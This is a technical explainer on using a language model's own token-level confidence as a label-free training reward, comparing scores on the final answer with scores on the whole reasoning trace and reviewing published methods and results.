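# Scoring a language model's confidence on the final answer or on the whole reasoning trace

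## How a model's confidence becomes a training reward

Confidence-based reinforcement learning trains language models that reason in writing before they answer, without using known correct answers. Reinforcement learning for these models usually works by having the model attempt a problem many times. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced that comparison with a confidence score, which they compute from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. A reward that comes from the model's own outputs alone is an intrinsic reward.

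A designer can measure confidence on the final answer, which is often only a few tokens long, or on everything the model wrote, which may run to thousands. The same attempt can score high on one measure and low on the other.

### Next-token probabilities and the parts of a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ entries. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes how the model generates them. At each position, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The system draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

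Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens the model produces. The distribution at step $t$ is then

$$p_t(v) = p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

the probability that token $v$ comes next, given the question and everything written so far. The model has to compute these distributions anyway in order to write, so a score built from them costs almost nothing extra.

The trace is everything the model writes in response to the question. It has two parts, the reasoning $r$ (also called the chain of thought) and the final answer $a$. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) make the same split but use different letters. In mathematics, the final answer is easy to extract because the prompt usually asks the model to put it inside `\boxed{}`, where a short program can find it.

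To score a model's confidence on its final answer, software must first locate that answer, whereas scoring the whole trace requires only the trace. Locating the answer can take extra work. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, append the words "So the answer is" to a finished trace, let the model complete the sentence, and then search the trace for a string that matches the completion. When the task is to write a program, there may be no short answer to locate.

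### Three measures of confidence at one token

The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it actually wrote:

$$\log p_t(y_t)$$

Token entropy is how spread out the whole distribution is. Low entropy means high confidence, so rewards use its negative:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced, is the distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely, to the model's distribution:

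$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

These three measures are different quantities, and entropy and self-certainty can disagree about which of two steps is more confident. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and at one step gives 97% to one token and 1% to each of the others. At another step, it splits almost evenly between two tokens and gives the remaining two a millionth each. Entropy (in natural logarithms) is about 0.17 at the first step and 0.69 at the second, so by that measure the first step is more confident. Self-certainty ranks them the other way, at about 2.1 for the first step and 5.9 for the second. It weights every vocabulary entry equally, so a model that gives most tokens almost no probability scores high even if it is split evenly between the last two.

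The choice of measure is separate from the choice of span, meaning the set of tokens over which the score is computed. Kang and colleagues keep the two apart in their notation, with one function for the confidence at each token and another that aggregates the values. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, write four published rewards as a single formula with an interchangeable measure $g$. Their average runs over the full response. Letting it run over any set of tokens $S$ gives

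$$C_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} g(p_t, y_t).$$

$C_S$ is trace confidence when $S$ contains every token of the trace, and answer confidence when $S$ contains only the final-answer tokens. The probability of each answer token is still conditional on the reasoning before it. In a 2,000-token trace with a 4-token answer, the answer supplies 0.2% of the terms in the trace average, so in practice trace confidence depends almost entirely on the reasoning tokens.

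One measure of confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Van Niekerk and colleagues average this gap over the answer, while Jin and colleagues average it over the whole response.

### From a score to an update

Most of this work borrows its training procedure from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The procedure repeats four steps.

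1. For one question, sample a group of $G$ traces from the current model.
2. Give each trace $i$ a score $u_i$.
3. Subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u))/\mathrm{std}(u)$.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that traces with a positive advantage become more probable and traces with a negative one less probable. Limits on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the update small.

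Developers previously trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a typical attempt would be. GRPO uses the group average instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a trace's advantage then depends only on how it compares with the other traces from the same prompt, so developers often sample many traces per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.

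*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the second step of the standard recipe, replacing the answer check with the self-certainty of the trace. Training used 7 traces per problem and 128 problems per update.

Replacing a correctness reward with a confidence score changes what happens when every trace in a group is wrong. A correctness reward gives every trace zero, so all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Confidence scores will still differ between traces, so the update will favour some wrong traces over others. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large those differences were. Scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 yield advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do scores of 0.753, 0.751, 0.749 and 0.747.

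A reward computed only on the final answer can still change the whole reasoning trace. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a trace receives that trace's advantage, so a reward computed on, for example, three answer tokens also raises or lowers the probability of the two thousand reasoning tokens before them.

### Why train without correct answers

The simplest reason to use confidence as a reward is that checking answers is expensive. Zhao and colleagues point out that checking mathematics requires expert solutions, while checking code requires thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. A paper by He and colleagues raises a longer-term worry that as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields, people will become less able to supply reliable answers. Confidence rewards also let a model adapt to the questions it is being tested on. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves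 Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) mostly train the model on the same benchmark questions they test it on, which is legitimate because the training doesn't use the answer key.

Majority voting is an alternative to confidence as a training reward. It samples several traces and treats the most frequent final answer as if it were correct. A program must be able to match the answers, so voting works for numerical results but not essays. Scoring confidence on the whole trace does not require answers that can be matched.

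Using confidence as a reward assumes that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. In support, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models are less confident on difficult problems. These findings support the assumption less than they seem to, because GRPO compares only different attempts at the same problem. The case for using confidence is also poor where a machine can easily check the answer. He and colleagues note that the result from a compiler or proof checker does not depend on the model's internal state.

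### The named methods, sorted by span

Six methods recur in this literature. Zhao and colleagues call their general approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) and their particular method Intuitor. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EM-RL, in which EM stands for entropy minimization. Prabhudesai and colleagues introduce RENT, and van Niekerk and colleagues introduce RLSF. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC). *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces confidence-as-a-reward (CRew).

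The formulas below follow the overview by He and colleagues, except the one for CRew, which follows Du and colleagues' own description. $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $M$ is the number in the final answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at step $t$.

| Method | Span | Measure | Score of one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF / Intuitor | whole trace | self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ |
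| EM-RL (first variant) | whole trace | log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| EM-RL (second variant), RENT | whole trace | negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$ |
| RLSC | whole trace | probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$ |
| RLSF | answer tokens | gap between the two likeliest tokens | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in a} \big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$ |
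| CRew | answer tokens | probability | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in a} p_t(y_t)$ |

RLSC multiplies token probabilities, while the other whole-trace methods take an average. The product shrinks with every token, so length alone can decide how traces rank. If each token has probability 0.99, a 100-token trace scores about 0.37 and a 1,000-token trace about 0.00004.

A paper's formula is a safer guide than its wording to which tokens are scored, because "answer" can include the reasoning. Li and colleagues write that they isolate "only the answer tokens", but they mean the entire response after the prompt, including the reasoning. Prabhudesai and colleagues refer in their abstract to confidence in the model's "generated answers", but their reward averages entropy over every token.

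The rows differ in more than span. Intuitor and RENT train with GRPO. EM-RL uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm of the same family, also with several traces per prompt, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). RLSC increases the log-likelihood of each sampled response in proportion to the probability the model had already given it. RLSF ranks ten traces per question by answer confidence and turns the ranking into pairs of preferred and rejected traces. It then either trains a separate reward model on the pairs, whose scores guide the reinforcement learning, or fine-tunes the model on them directly. The basic form of CRew scores finished solutions without any training. Its training variant, CRew-DPO, uses the correct answers to sort solutions before it forms pairs, so it is not label-free. Comparing published results for a whole-trace method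 and an answer-token method therefore also compares their algorithms, their confidence measures and often their base models.

### Two ways to test a score

The first kind of test leaves the model unchanged. A researcher collects finished traces, computes the score for each, and only then brings in the correct answers to see whether right traces score higher than wrong ones. There are several ways to express the outcome:

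- Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ traces for each question and reports how often that one is right. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and made the selection from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of them.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right trace outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. Jin and colleagues report the rank-biserial correlation, which is the same information on a scale from −1 to 1.
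- Correlation with accuracy can also compare spans directly. Prabhudesai and colleagues computed it for several choices of which tokens to include.

A recent variant, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), predicts correctness using only the sequence of token confidences, without the question, the text or the answer.

A ranking test is less informative about training if it pools questions or uses traces that the scoring model did not write. Easy questions tend to bring both high confidence and high accuracy, so a pooled AUROC can look respectable even if the score cannot separate good from bad attempts at any single question, and GRPO uses only that separation. Best-of-N avoids this problem. Du and colleagues test CRew partly on traces from other models, using RewardMATH, a benchmark with one correct and nine incorrect solutions per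 problem, written by 14 different models. There, unlike in training, the score reflects one model's confidence in an answer at the end of another model's reasoning.

In the second kind of test, researchers train a model with the score as its reward and track how the model changes. For example, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems and at intervals had it attempt each problem in a competition set 32 times. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They also tracked how often the intrinsic reward agreed with the reward that correct answers would have given, which shows whether a rising score still reflects correctness.

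A confidence score that ranks traces well may not work well as a training reward. A ranking test uses traces the model wrote without being rewarded for high scores. Training rewards high scores thousands of times, so any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it is related to correctness. For example, average token entropy falls when the model reasons confidently, but it also falls when the model repeats itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

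No such score can catch an error that the model makes on every attempt, and a reward drawn from the model's own outputs will reinforce it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) raises this objection against all self-referential methods. Other errors depend on which span is scored. A score on the answer tokens can reward an arbitrary answer if the model has committed to it by the time it writes it down, while a score on the whole trace can reward smooth, predictable prose that carries a mistake from one line to the next. The choice of span therefore depends on which score tracks correctness more closely and what each one rewards by mistake.

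## Three probabilities that are all called confidence in an answer

"Confidence in an answer" can refer to three different probabilities. The joint probability, $p(r,a\mid x)$, is the chance that the model responds to question $x$ with reasoning $r$ followed by answer $a$. The conditional probability, $p(a\mid r,x)$, is the chance that it gives answer $a$ once it has written reasoning $r$. The marginal probability, $p(a\mid x)$, is the chance that it gives answer $a$ after any reasoning. For a trace of a few hundred tokens, these might be $10^{-52}$, 0.82 and 0.24.

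### How the three fit together

The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the trace has $T$ tokens and the last $M$ of them are the answer, the product splits where the answer begins:

$$p(r,a\mid x)=\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T-M}p_t(y_t)}_{p(r\mid x)}\;\times\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=T-M+1}^{T}p_t(y_t)}_{p(a\mid r,x)}$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

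$$\log p(r,a\mid x)=\log p(r\mid x)+\log p(a\mid r,x)$$

The joint log-probability $\log p(r,a\mid x)$ is exactly the sum of $\log p(r\mid x)$ and $\log p(a\mid r,x)$. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this sum in *PiCSAR* to choose among sampled solutions. They call the first term the reasoning confidence and the second the answer confidence. Words that introduce the answer, such as "The answer is", count as reasoning here because they come before it.

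A model can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning, and the marginal adds up their contributions:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid r,x)$$

The marginal probability is therefore the average of the conditional probability over all chains, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it.

The joint probability measures how typical a text is of the model's writing, which depends on vocabulary, notation and length as well as on the answer. The conditional measures how firmly this reasoning leads to this answer. It can be close to 1 for a wrong answer if the mistake came early and everything after it followed correctly. The marginal measures how often the model reaches this answer, so it is the same for every trace that ends in that answer, however good the reasoning is.

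Among the reward methods introduced earlier, RLSC uses the joint probability itself as its score, and the first variant of EM-RL uses the logarithm of the joint probability, divided by $T$. CRew averages the token probabilities whose product is the conditional probability. Majority voting estimates which answer has the highest marginal probability. Entropy, self-certainty and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens describe the shape of each next-token distribution, regardless of which token the model wrote, so they are none of these three probabilities.

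The marginal is easy to confuse with the probability that the model would give the answer without reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two. A model might almost always get a long multiplication right when it works through the steps, but almost never when it answers immediately. The marginal for the right answer is then high, because it takes the reasoning into account.

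The conditional probability of an answer depends on everything already in the context, including earlier answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model reasoned about and answered each of 200 questions about images several times, with all previous rounds kept in the context. After a single round, the log-probability of the answer rose almost to zero, which means near certainty, but accuracy did not improve.

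### A collapsed answer and a change of wording

Because the answer is a small part of a trace, a whole-trace average may hardly change when the answer's probability drops sharply. For example, a trace might have 400 reasoning tokens and 4 answer tokens. The reasoning tokens have an average log-probability of −0.30 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a probability of about 0.74 per token. Each answer token has a log-probability of −0.05 nats, so the answer's probability given the reasoning is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82.

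If the log-probability of each answer token falls to −1.5 nats, the answer's probability drops to $e^{-6}$, about 0.0025, so the model would give this answer after this reasoning roughly once in 400 attempts. The average over all 404 tokens goes from −0.298 to −0.312, a change of 0.014. If the answer instead stays as it was and the model words its reasoning a little more conventionally, raising the log-probability by 0.02 nats per reasoning token, the average rises by 0.020, which is a larger change than the one caused by the answer becoming very unlikely.

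Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them does not help. The answer's collapse costs 5.8 nats and the change of wording is worth 8.

In real traces, the reasoning accounts for at least this large a share of the total. Leang and colleagues measured both terms on MATH500, a set of competition-style math problems. For Gemma-2-9B's correct solutions, which were fairly short, the reasoning averaged −18.6 nats and the answer −0.37. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were −246 and −0.97. The answer accounts for about 2% of the total for Gemma and 0.4% for the Llama model.

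In a plain sum, the answer term mostly breaks ties between chains with similar reasoning scores. Leang and colleagues give an example in which a girl reads for 105 minutes at 2 pages every 1.5 minutes. Two solutions are alike in structure and length, but one divides 105 by 1.5 and doesn't double the result. Its lower answer confidence is enough to give the correct solution the higher score.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) rejects the joint probability as a measure of confidence. It argues that some tokens in a reasoning chain carry the derivation while others serve only grammar and flow, and that the joint probability shrinks as the response gets longer, whatever its quality. The paper instead tries to approximate the marginal probability without summing over every possible chain.

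### One confident chain against eight ordinary ones

The conditional and the marginal can also disagree about which answer the model is more confident in. Suppose that for some question a model has only nine chains of reasoning available. It writes chain A with probability 0.2 and each of the eight others with probability 0.1. After chain A it answers "12" with probability 0.99 and "15" otherwise. After any of the other eight it answers "15" with probability 0.95 and "12" otherwise. Then

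$$p(\text{"12"}\mid x)=0.2\times0.99+8\times0.1\times0.05=0.238$$

and $p(\text{"15"}\mid x)$ is 0.762.

| | Chain A, ending in "12" | One of the other chains, ending in "15" |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Marginal | 0.238 | 0.762 |

The joint and the conditional both favour "12". The marginal favours "15" by more than three to one.

The arithmetic does not show which answer is right. The argument for trusting the marginal comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones do. There are many ways to make a mistake, so incorrect chains should reach different answers. This argument is weaker where a model has one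 common misconception, because the eight chains might then be eight wordings of the same mistake, and the marginal would still add up their probabilities.

Adding up wordings can also be an advantage. If the eight chains are paraphrases of one sound argument, the joint splits that argument's probability eight ways, and a rival argument with a single stock phrasing comes out ahead. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, raise this objection to power sampling, a technique that raises the probability of each complete trace to some power $\alpha>1$, rescales so that the total is one, and samples from the result. Likely traces become likelier still. They apply the power to the marginal instead:

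$$p_\alpha(a\mid x)=\frac{p(a\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

With nine chains, squaring the joint probabilities raises the chance of "12" from 0.238 to 0.353, and taking the fourth power raises it to 0.70. Squaring the marginal probabilities instead lowers it from 0.238 to 0.089. As the exponent $\alpha$ grows, the sharpened joint concentrates on chain A and the sharpened marginal on "15", the answer that majority voting would choose given enough samples. Arzhantsev and colleagues report that their method outperformed power sampling on mathematics and code in tests on Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics, it came close to majority voting without clearly improving on it.

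### Estimating the marginal

Nobody can list every chain a model might write, so researchers estimate the marginal from samples. The usual way is to count. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, define an answer's confidence as the share of $N$ sampled traces that end on it:

$$\hat p(a\mid x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[a_i=a]$$

Counts from small samples are noisy. For "12" in the nine-chain example, the standard error is about 0.15 with 8 samples and 0.05 with 64. Counts also depend on the sampling settings. Wang and colleagues sampled Google's PaLM model at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Their counts estimate the marginal under those settings, which can differ from the marginal under the model's raw probabilities.

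Another way is to sample chains of reasoning and average the conditional probability of one fixed answer over them. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They use known reference answers, so their rewards require labels, but the estimate works for any candidate answer. This method removes the noise from sampling the final answer. In the nine-chain example, that lowers the standard error at 8 samples only from 0.15 to 0.13, because most of the noise comes from which chain the model writes.

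The order of averaging and taking logarithms makes a larger difference. The logarithm of the marginal for "12" is −1.44. Taking the logarithm of each conditional first and then averaging over chains gives −2.40, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.238. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, so this shortcut errs on the low side. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore use up to 32 chains per question when they want a close estimate of the log-marginal.

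One could also add up the exact joint probabilities of the distinct traces in a sample, since the model already computes them during generation. This works well with nine chains, because the chance of missing any given chain with probability 0.1 is only about 1.5% after 40 samples. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that the sampling error of such probability-based estimates shrinks exponentially with more samples, faster than that of counting, but at a rate that depends on how probable the reasoning path is. This dependence is a serious obstacle for long reasoning. The 404-token trace above has a joint probability of about $10^{-52}$, so the model will almost certainly never write it twice, and the sum over 64 such traces is still practically zero.

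### Correcting for length

The standard correction for the joint's bias towards short texts, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues tested how this correction affects voting. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PaLM with 540 billion parameters reached 74.4% accuracy by plain majority vote. When they weighted each vote by the trace's raw joint probability, accuracy fell to 59.9%. With length-normalised weights, it was 74.1%.

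The near-tie arose because the normalised weights were too similar to change the vote much, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the model could not distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They also tried scoring each answer by the average normalised weight of its traces, so that the number of traces no longer counted, and accuracy fell to 22.1%. Presumably an answer that appeared once, in a trace with a slightly higher weight, could then beat one that appeared dozens of times. PaLM predates the models now trained to reason at length, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

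Normalising by length also lets predictable padding raise the score. If the model adds 100 tokens at −0.05 nats each to the 404-token trace, the average rises from −0.298 to −0.248. That rise is over three times as large as the drop when the answer's probability collapsed.

There is also some dispute over whether to correct for length at all. Leang and colleagues prefer the plain sum because wrong solutions tend to be long. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrong solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 15,761 tokens and right ones 5,651. But these averages cover the whole competition, and hard problems lead to both longer attempts and more failures. The figures therefore do not show that the shorter of two attempts at the same problem is the better one.

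Their normalised variant divides only the reasoning term by its length and leaves the answer term as a sum:

$$\frac{1}{T-M}\log p(r\mid x)+\log p(a\mid r,x)$$

This almost reverses the balance between the answer and the wording. In the 404-token example, the score falls from −0.50 to −6.30 when the answer's probability collapses, while the change of wording moves it by just 0.02. Even so, in Leang and colleagues' comparisons on models without extended reasoning, the variant did better than the plain sum in 20 of 40 cases.

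### Answers with several tokens or several forms

The conditional probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, but many methods use an average instead. The choice matters most when only one token is in doubt. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, the product is 0.097, the geometric mean is 0.56, and the ordinary mean, which CRew uses, is 0.77. Answers often look like this because brackets, fraction commands and units are nearly certain once the model has begun writing them, so they raise the average even when a digit has a low probability.

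Averaging can also change which of two answers ranks higher. A one-token answer with probability 0.7 scores higher than a five-token answer with probability 0.9 per token if the score is the product of the token probabilities (0.7 against 0.59), but lower if it is their average (0.7 against 0.9). Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe dividing by answer length as only a different weighting of the examples. That is true in their setting, where every attempt at a question gets its score from the same reference answer. In label-free training, attempts at the same question can end on different answers of different lengths, so dividing by length can change how they rank.

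The scoring method must also define where an answer ends. The probability of writing "12" next includes cases where the model continues to "120" or "12.5", so it is not the probability of answering 12. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* resolves this by counting a closing marker as part of the answer. Leang and colleagues append an instruction to state the final answer and score the answer after that. However, they extract the answer from the finished chain, so it already appears in the text they count as reasoning. Their sum therefore counts the answer twice and is not exactly the log-probability of the trace. If a chain contains no answer, they use −10 nats for the missing term. Replacing this with −20 or −100 left accuracy unchanged at 53.4%.

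Equivalent forms of an answer cause a different problem. Suppose a model answers "1/2" in 30% of its attempts, "0.5" in 30% and "2" in 40%. A vote over strings selects "2", although 60% of the attempts reach one half. The problem can also arise within a single trace. After the reasoning has established that the value is one half, the model may give "1/2" and "0.5" a conditional probability of about 0.5 each, which looks like uncertainty about the value. When votes are counted, a program that recognises equal expressions can merge them. An answer-token score takes more work because someone has to list the possible forms and add their probabilities.

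### Proofs, programs and essays

A proof has no short result to locate, because readers judge the argument itself. Arzhantsev and colleagues treat everything after the private reasoning as the answer, but that answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so it can have the same dilution problem. For example, one wrong comparison sign can make a program fail, and that sign is one token among several hundred.

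The probability of a long answer is also too small to be useful. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, models gave reference proofs an average log-probability of roughly −1.1 nats per token even after training. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-96}$. Rewarding a Llama model with the raw probability of the reference proof barely changed the proof's average log-probability per token (−1.287 before training and −1.286 after). Using the log-probability as the reward raised it to −1.112.

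Voting requires answers that a program can match, but long answers rarely match even when they agree. Two programs may implement the same algorithm with different variable names, and two proofs may use different lemmas. To avoid counting repeated answers, Arzhantsev and colleagues sample several chains of reasoning and then write one answer token by token, choosing tokens that are likely after all of the chains. But their formula still treats every distinct string as a separate answer, so it doesn't combine the probabilities of two equivalent programs.

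The marginal has no clear meaning for essays, because there is no agreed rule for when two essays give the same answer. Leang and colleagues restrict their method to problems with definite answers, and Du and colleagues present CRew as a reward mainly for such problems. A whole-trace score for an essay measures only how typical the text is of the model's writing.

### P(True)

P(True) is also called a confidence score, but it comes from a separate question to the model. After the model has written a solution, a second prompt shows it the question and the text and asks whether the text is correct. P(True) is the probability the model then gives to the word "true":

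$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{"true"}\mid x,\,r,\,a,\,\text{"Is this correct?"})$$

Du and colleagues test a version with "yes" and "no". Jang and colleagues take the measure from Kadavath and others (2022). They either ask about the whole chain of reasoning at once or ask about each statement and average the results.

The joint, conditional and marginal are probabilities of text that the model writes as its solution, whereas P(True) is the probability of a verdict on that text. A chain of reasoning with a joint probability of $10^{-52}$ can have a P(True) of 0.9, and a model can fluently write a solution that it would reject if asked. The notation sometimes hides this difference. Jang and colleagues write their P(True) score for reasoning as $C(r\mid x)$ and multiply it by $C(a\mid x,r)$, which looks exactly like the chain rule for the joint. Both factors are probabilities of verdicts, so the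 product doesn't measure how likely the model was to write the trace.

P(True) needs no answer span, so it can be applied to a proof or to reasoning on its own, and studies of faulty reasoning use it this way. It requires an extra pass through the model, and it relies on the model's skill at judging solutions, which is different from solving problems. Du and colleagues point out that a model is trained extensively to solve problems but little to judge solutions, and they offer this as a reason why their yes-or-no version did poorly.

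## Which tokens best separate right answers from wrong ones

All three research groups that have compared the start and end of a trace found that confidence in tokens near the end is better evidence of correctness. Results conflict on whether to score only the answer. In one set of tests, answer confidence identified right solutions far better than whole-trace confidence did. In another, confidence in the answer tokens had little to do with accuracy, and confidence in the last stretch of the response was a much better predictor.

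### Chain-of-thought decoding

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, introduced answer-only scoring as a way to detect whether a model had reasoned. They worked mainly with pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Given a question in a bare "Q: … A:" format, such a model usually answers immediately, and often wrongly. They had Google's PaLM-2 Large generate ten replies, each starting with a different one of the ten most likely first tokens and continuing with the most likely token at every step. Some of the replies contained step-by-step reasoning.

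To find those replies automatically, they scored each one by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. Van Niekerk and colleagues later used the same score for RLSF.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the price of 16 glasses at \$5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. Its most likely reply was "\$60.00", with a gap of 0.029, and most of the other replies shown also give 60. In one reply, the model worked through the prices and reached 64, the right answer, with a gap of 0.994. A majority vote would have chosen 60.

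Wang and Zhou compared this score with the probability of the whole reply on the first 100 questions of GSM8K and on a task that asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| How the reply was chosen | GSM8K (first 100) | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at every step | 44% | 57% |
| Best of ten by log-probability of the whole reply | 37% | 55% |
| Best of ten by log-probability per token | 51% | 57% |
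| Best of ten by answer gap | 72% | 95% |

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because much of what the score detected was the presence of reasoning. Wang and Zhou checked the GSM8K replies by hand and found that 88% of those with the largest answer gap contained a chain of thought. On the other task, one reply correctly stated that Nicolas Cage was born in an even year but gave no reasoning, and its gap was 0.0. Models trained to reason do so on nearly every attempt, so a useful score now has to separate good reasoning from bad, not just detect reasoning.

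Wang and Zhou also tried the probability of the top answer token alone, which did slightly worse than the gap. They decided against entropy because they considered it inaccurate for models with large vocabularies.

### Answer confidence against perplexity

Du and colleagues compared answer confidence with whole-trace confidence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. Their answer score, CRew, is the mean probability of the tokens inside `\boxed{}`. Their whole-trace score is perplexity, the reciprocal of the length-normalised probability, so the solution with the lowest perplexity has the highest average log-probability. They also had the model rate solutions on a five-point scale, and separately tested their yes-or-no version of P(True).

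The table gives the percentage of problems each method got right. On RewardMATH, the task is to pick the one correct solution out of ten. On MATH500, the model wrote 16 solutions of its own to each problem, and Du and colleagues used the score to choose one or to weight a vote among them.

| Score | RewardMATH | MATH500, best of 16 | MATH500, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice or plain vote) | 10.00 | – | 78.2 |
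| Perplexity | 2.07 | 55.8 | 79.0 |
| Five-point rating | 13.25 | 64.0 | 78.2 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 16.56 | 67.4 | 78.8 |
| Answer confidence | 27.12 | 72.2 | 79.2 |

Answer confidence leads in every column. In best-of-16 it beats perplexity by 16.4 points, or 82 of the 500 problems, but as a voting weight it beats perplexity by only one problem and plain voting by five. A weighted vote depends mostly on how many traces reach each answer. If nine traces reach one answer and five reach another, the five win only if their average weight is more than 1.8 times as high.

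Choosing the most confident of 16 answers also added just one point to the model's ordinary accuracy on MATH500, which Du and colleagues report as 71.2% without any selection. The actual gain may be somewhat larger. They sampled the 16 solutions at temperature 1.0, and if the 71.2% comes from a lower temperature, a random pick from the 16 would probably score below that. Selecting by perplexity gave solutions that were right much less often than the model's ordinary attempts.

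### How a score can do worse than chance

Random choice would pick the right RewardMATH solution 10% of the time. Choosing the solution with the lowest perplexity, meaning the text most predictable to Qwen, picked the right one only 2.07% of the time.

The main reason to expect odd behaviour here is that Qwen did not write these solutions. RewardMATH draws on 14 different models. Suppose the writer of a solution has next-token distribution $q_t$ and the scoring model has $p_t$. The expected negative log-probability of the next token is then

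$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q_t}\big[-\log p_t(v)\big]=H(q_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\parallel p_t).$$

$H(q_t)$ is the writer's own uncertainty. The second term measures how much the writer differs from the scorer in wording, notation and layout as well as in mathematics. It is zero when a model scores text that it sampled itself at temperature 1.0, because the two distributions are the same. When the model scores text by 14 other models, the term varies by writer, so perplexity partly ranks the solutions by how closely their style resembles the scorer's.

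If differences in style were unrelated to correctness, the result would stay at 10%. Since it falls to 2%, the wrong solutions must tend to be more predictable than the right ones, or at least vary more in predictability. Greater variation would be enough because the score picks the most predictable of the ten solutions, and nine of them are wrong.

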